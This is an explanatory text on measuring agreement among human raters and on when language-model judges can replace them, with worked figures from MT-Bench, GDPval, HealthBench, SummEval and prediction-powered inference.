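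Narrow questions can still be better than broad ones. If a company wants to find responses that say water shrinks when it freezes, "Does the response say that water shrinks when it freezes?" is a better question than "Is the response good?" To check whether the narrow questions leave out something important, the company can ask a separate group to judge the same responses overall. If answers to the narrow questions predict the overall judgements poorly, the narrow questions have increased agreement but made the ratings less valid.

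### Reporting the procedure

Readers can't tell how a company achieved its agreement rate unless it describes the procedure. The company should report how many raters it screened out and why, and whether raters could see or discuss one another's answers. It should also report the results of any drift checks, even if they found no drift.

The method of combining judgements also affects the results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reported that language models' agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 higher on average when the models were compared with the majority of three people instead of with each person separately, although the models' labels were the same in both cases. The rule for ties can matter too. Brassard and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the better label, which would raise the scores of explanations that divided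 the raters.

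## When can a language model replace human raters?

A language model can do some of the raters' work if its judgements match people's closely enough on a sample of the same task. As with human raters, how closely they must match depends on whether the company needs reliable averages or reliable verdicts on single responses.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model whose prompt contains a response and instructions for judging it. For the freezer question, the prompt could include the user's question, response B and a request to score the response's accuracy from 1 to 5. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the response, C is everything else in the prompt, such as the question and the rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. Because the verdict depends on C, a judge's test results apply only to the model and prompt tested.

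*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a language model as a judge. The model can choose between two responses, score a single response, or grade a response using a correct answer it has been given. The model usually writes its verdict as text, but researchers can also read the probability it gives to each possible score and average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4.

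Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter artificial training data and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge that supplied the rewards is a poor evaluator of the finished model, for the same reason that a reward model is.

### MT-Bench in 2023

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer them. GPT-4 compared the answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. These are the agreement rates for the first part of each question:

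| | GPT-4 with people | People with people | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

A language model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it makes fewer random mistakes. Suppose people and GPT-4 make mistakes independently and all pairs of responses are equally hard to judge. If two people agree 81% of the time, each chooses wrongly about 10.6% of the time, and if GPT-4 agrees with a person 85% of the time, it chooses wrongly about 5.5% of the time. Even a judge that made no mistakes would agree with a person only about 89% of the time.

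GPT-4 could also have reached 85% by sharing people's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations.

The result also depends on which models the judge compared. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, to GPT-4, so many pairs had an obvious winner. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were furthest apart. A company comparing two versions of its own chatbot is likely to see agreement near 70%.

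Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look strong. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, Anthropic's first Claude model agreed with users 84% of the time when ties were excluded, almost as often as GPT-4 (87%). But excluding ties left only 48% of the comparisons for Claude, against 63% for GPT-4, partly because Claude changed its verdict more often when the order of the answers changed. With ties counted, agreement was 53% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4.

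In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. The number fell to six when the prompt told it to work out its own answer first, and to three when the prompt included an answer it had produced beforehand.

The researchers also showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have covered things the raters had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

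These models are long out of date, but later studies have followed the study's method of comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

### Judging expert work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested whether models could do tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a presentation or an engineering drawing. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The main results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Even at an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

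OpenAI, which ran the project, therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. The researchers scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's work as 0. Agreement was one minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a win counted as 50% agreement. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

The five-point gap is substantial when scores are compared with chance. Two graders choosing at random among the three outcomes would score 56%, because a tie always earns at least half credit. Experts scored about 15 points above that and the grader about 10, so the grader's margin over chance was about two-thirds of the experts' margin.

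These averages leave out 12 tasks that the grader often couldn't handle, for example because they required internet access. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which are the ones a company would most want to use it on. Patwardhan and colleagues link this lower agreement to evidence that models favour their own responses, a tendency Epoch AI also found. The researchers still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

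In medicine, a language model has agreed with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical conversations, scores responses against written criteria, and physicians have also checked some of those responses. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 of the physicians' judgements, each about whether a response met a criterion. Gemma scored 0.698 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met". Physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues.

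When Gemma replaced GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, one OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the test's hardest questions. Two graders can be equally accurate and still produce different scores if their mistakes run in opposite directions. If one wrongly passes 10% of criteria and the other wrongly fails 10%, their scores will differ by 20 points. The gap between Gemma and GPT-4.1 also varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them all.

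### When the yardstick is noisy

Even a perfect language model judge will look imperfect if researchers check it against an unreliable human panel. If the judge gave exactly the average scores that a very large number of similar raters would give, its correlation with the panel's average scores would be only √R, where R is the reliability of those averages.

Narayanan reports a reliability of 0.792 for the three SummEval experts' coherence scores, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with them is √0.792, or 0.89. For a single expert, reliability is 0.559 and the ceiling is 0.75. The largest judge in that study, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.57 with the three experts. Dividing by 0.89 gives 0.64, an estimate of its correlation with a very large panel of such experts. Most of the gap between 0.57 and a perfect correlation therefore came from the judge's errors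 rather than the experts'. The calculation assumes that these errors are unrelated, and a judge that shared the experts' errors could exceed the ceiling.

Correcting for noise doesn't help if the panel measured the wrong thing. Averaged over all four qualities, the same judge's correlation was 0.55 with SummEval's experts but 0.04 with its crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers' scores were also reliable. When Narayanan tried six sizes of judge, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or below. A researcher with only the crowdworkers' scores could have concluded that larger judges were no better.

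Narayanan cites *Beyond Correlation* (2025), in which Elangovan and colleagues separated items by how certain human raters were and found that the uncertain items make a language model judge look better than it is. Suppose two people agree on 95% of clear items, while the judge agrees with a person on 80%. On unclear items, suppose everyone guesses and agreement is 50%. If all the items are clear, the judge trails people by 15 points. If four-fifths are unclear, people agree with each other 59% of the time and the judge agrees with them 56% of the time, so it looks nearly as good as a person. Reporting the clear items separately would show the 15-point gap.

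Some items have more than one defensible rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) compares asking raters for a single answer with letting them select every answer they find reasonable. Asking for a single answer can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses have one right label, which people always choose. The other 40 could reasonably get either label, but people choose "acceptable" 80% of the time. A judge that labels all 40 "acceptable" will match people more often than one that labels them all "unacceptable", and this advantage can outweigh its errors on the other 60.

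- Judge 1 is right on all 60 clear responses and calls the other 40 "unacceptable". It agrees with people 68% of the time.
- Judge 2 is wrong on ten clear responses and calls the other 40 "acceptable". It agrees with people 82% of the time.

If raters could select both labels, Judge 1 would score 100% and Judge 2 would score 90%.

### The alternative annotator test

These figures don't establish whether a judge is good enough to use. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. They recommend using at least three raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

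1. Leave out one rater, say Ana. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely Ana does. With labels, this is the share of the other raters who chose the same label.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. Items where they did equally well count towards both.
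3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than Ana's share minus a margin, ε. The margin gives the judge credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge does better than Ana on 20, Ana does better on 25, and they do equally well on 55. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 75% of items, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 80%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share has to be convincingly above 60%. The p-value is about 0.014, so the judge succeeds against Ana, and it passes the whole test if the results for two other raters are similar. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge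 fails against Ana.

The margin can therefore determine whether a judge passes, and it depends on how much accuracy a company would give up to save money. It is widest for experts, because their time costs the most, so a judge can pass while being noticeably worse than the experts it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models as judges on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none passed their test on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed as good as a person two years earlier. This doesn't prove that the judges were worse than people, because MT-Bench has only about two raters per item. Excluding one often left a single person to compare with, which makes the test harder to pass.

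Results also varied within a task. Every model that could process images passed the test for the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on the lesions' shape. On SummEval, no judge passed with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four examples of human ratings.

A judge that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score on this test, so a judge scores higher when it shares the raters' mistakes. The same is true of any comparison with raters.

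### Results for newer judges

The original test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the evidence shows that it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

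Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, although not every model could process every type. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%), or 95 (47%) counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods. The higher figure is slightly inflated because each extra method gives a model another chance to pass by luck.

The average also hides large differences between models. Eleven of the 18 were small open models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, while two small Llama models each passed on two of 12.

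Whether a model judge passed depended as much on the task as on the model. Every judge passed on the dataset of restaurant review sentiment, but none passed on any of four others, which included ratings of persuasiveness and hate speech. In a dataset on loneliness, alpha was 0.90 among the human raters and fell to 0.61 when even the best judge replaced one of them.

One dataset, of small photographs, had correct answers as well as human labels, so the researchers could check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

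Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha, the measure of agreement among the human raters, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. A judge can also pass by following the larger of two groups with different views, so a company that cares about both groups should test the judge against each separately.

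Combining language model judges may help when a single judge is not good enough. Subasic and colleagues found that single judges were unreliable on long conversations, but a trained combination of judges had about a 30% higher correlation with human raters.

### Small changes to the input

A language model judge that agreed with people on one set of responses may still give different verdicts after trivial changes to its instructions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend checking for this before comparing the judge with people. They add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the instructions, then test whether the judge's scores still measure quality in the same way. This check needs no human ratings, so it is a cheap way to reject bad judges.

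Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed the responses instead. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability more than rewording did on two of the three benchmarks where they tested both. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 AI agent transcripts that the researchers had edited to satisfy the rubric, but only 11 of the 16 edited to break it. With 10 to 16 items per benchmark, these results can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

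A language model can score responses consistently and still score them wrongly. Tiwari had two small models score the same 300 responses three times. Llama 3 8B gave 97% of responses the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92% and 0.34. The human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations.

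### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

A company can combine an LLM judge with human raters through prediction-powered inference, the method used in the earlier example to correct cheap raters' scores with experts' scores. It takes the judge's average score on many responses and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a small random sample.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula:

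estimate = λ × (judge's average on responses without human ratings) + average of (human score − λ × judge's score) on responses with them

The number λ sets how much weight the judge's ratings get. Suppose those ratings average 7.8 out of 10 on 10,000 responses that people haven't rated. On another 500 responses, human ratings average 6.9 and the judge's average 7.7. With λ at 1, the estimate is 7.8 + (6.9 − 7.7), or 7.0. With λ at 0.5, it is 6.95, and with λ at 0, it is 6.9, the average of the human ratings alone.

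The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. But people have to rate a random sample, and any mistakes these raters share remain in the estimate.

How much a judge reduces the number of human ratings needed depends on the correlation, ρ, between its scores and the human scores. If the judge has scored a very large number of responses and λ is chosen to minimize the error variance, that variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human ratings alone. Each human rating used with the judge is then as informative as 1 / (1 − ρ²) human ratings used alone. With a correlation of 0.6, that is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56.

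| Correlation between judge and people | What 500 human ratings are worth, at most |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.6 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

In the earlier example comparing two versions of a chatbot, the company needed 784 comparisons. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce that to about 502 and save nearly $1,200 in rater pay.

The relevant correlation between a judge model and human raters is the one for the quantity the company wants to estimate. A judge that can distinguish good models from bad ones may correlate strongly with human raters across models of very different quality, but much more weakly across responses from a single model.

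Noise in the human ratings also limits how many of them a language model judge can replace. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, its correlation with their ratings can't exceed √R, where R is the reliability of the ratings. A human rating used with the judge is therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − R) human ratings used alone. For a single SummEval expert rating coherence, R is 0.559, so the limit is about 2.3 even if the judge is perfect.

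### The limit for the newest models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, corrections like this one can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about half.

Suppose a set of questions has right and wrong answers, a new model answers 90% of them correctly, and the judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90% of the time. A judge could reach 90% by calling every answer correct, but its verdicts would provide no information. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches all ten wrong answers in every 100 but also rejects ten correct ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.67, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In this best case, the value of a label is always twice the model's accuracy, so it cannot exceed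 two.

The calculation assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts that are correct more than half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. The last assumption may not hold, because a judge that couldn't have solved a problem may still recognise a mistake in the solution, especially if it has a reference answer or can run the code. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that checks answers more accurately than the model produces them.

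But a company testing its best model often has no stronger judge. Most judges will also fall short of the limit, because few make only the most useful kind of mistake. On questions of taste, it is less clear what it means for a judge to be more accurate than a model, so the company has to measure the correlation and calculate the saving from it.

### Dividing the work

Developers mostly use model judges for frequent checks, such as comparing dozens of versions during training, and human raters for difficult work and important decisions. For example, *GDPval* uses experts for its main results and provides an automated grader for outside researchers who can't afford experts.

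According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations that use a language model as a judge either treat its verdicts as the truth or use rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts.

A judge is also useful when the original raters are no longer available. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business executives' decisions, points out that adding new models becomes harder once the organisation loses access to its experts. If the organisation has already checked a judge against the experts' ratings, it can use the judge for later models. But those models may make mistakes that were absent from the responses the experts rated, so the check gradually becomes less relevant.

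Checking a language model judge also takes human ratings, but choosing the items carefully can reduce the number. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 random sets of items and keep the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its level over the whole collection. People then rate only that set. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by 32.5% on average. The method works only if a set that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

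Another approach is to send people only the hard items. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels the better response in every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. Labels that the reward model contradicts or only weakly supports are the most likely to be wrong. The researchers automatically reverse the most strongly contradicted labels, send other doubtful pairs to people, then train a new reward model and repeat. On two datasets, the final labels were about as accurate as a full set of human labels, with 6–7% of the human work.

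The researchers used this method to prepare training data. In an evaluation, a company also has to count the judge's verdicts on the other items, because the hard items alone are not representative.

The company also needs people to check some of the responses that looked easy, because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Suppose a judge sends 200 of 1,000 responses to people and makes mistakes on 5% of the other 800, leaving 40 mistakes undetected. If people also rate a random 50 of those 800, they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake. The company can use the same 50 ratings to correct the judge's average score on the easy responses, though the correction will be imprecise with so few ratings.
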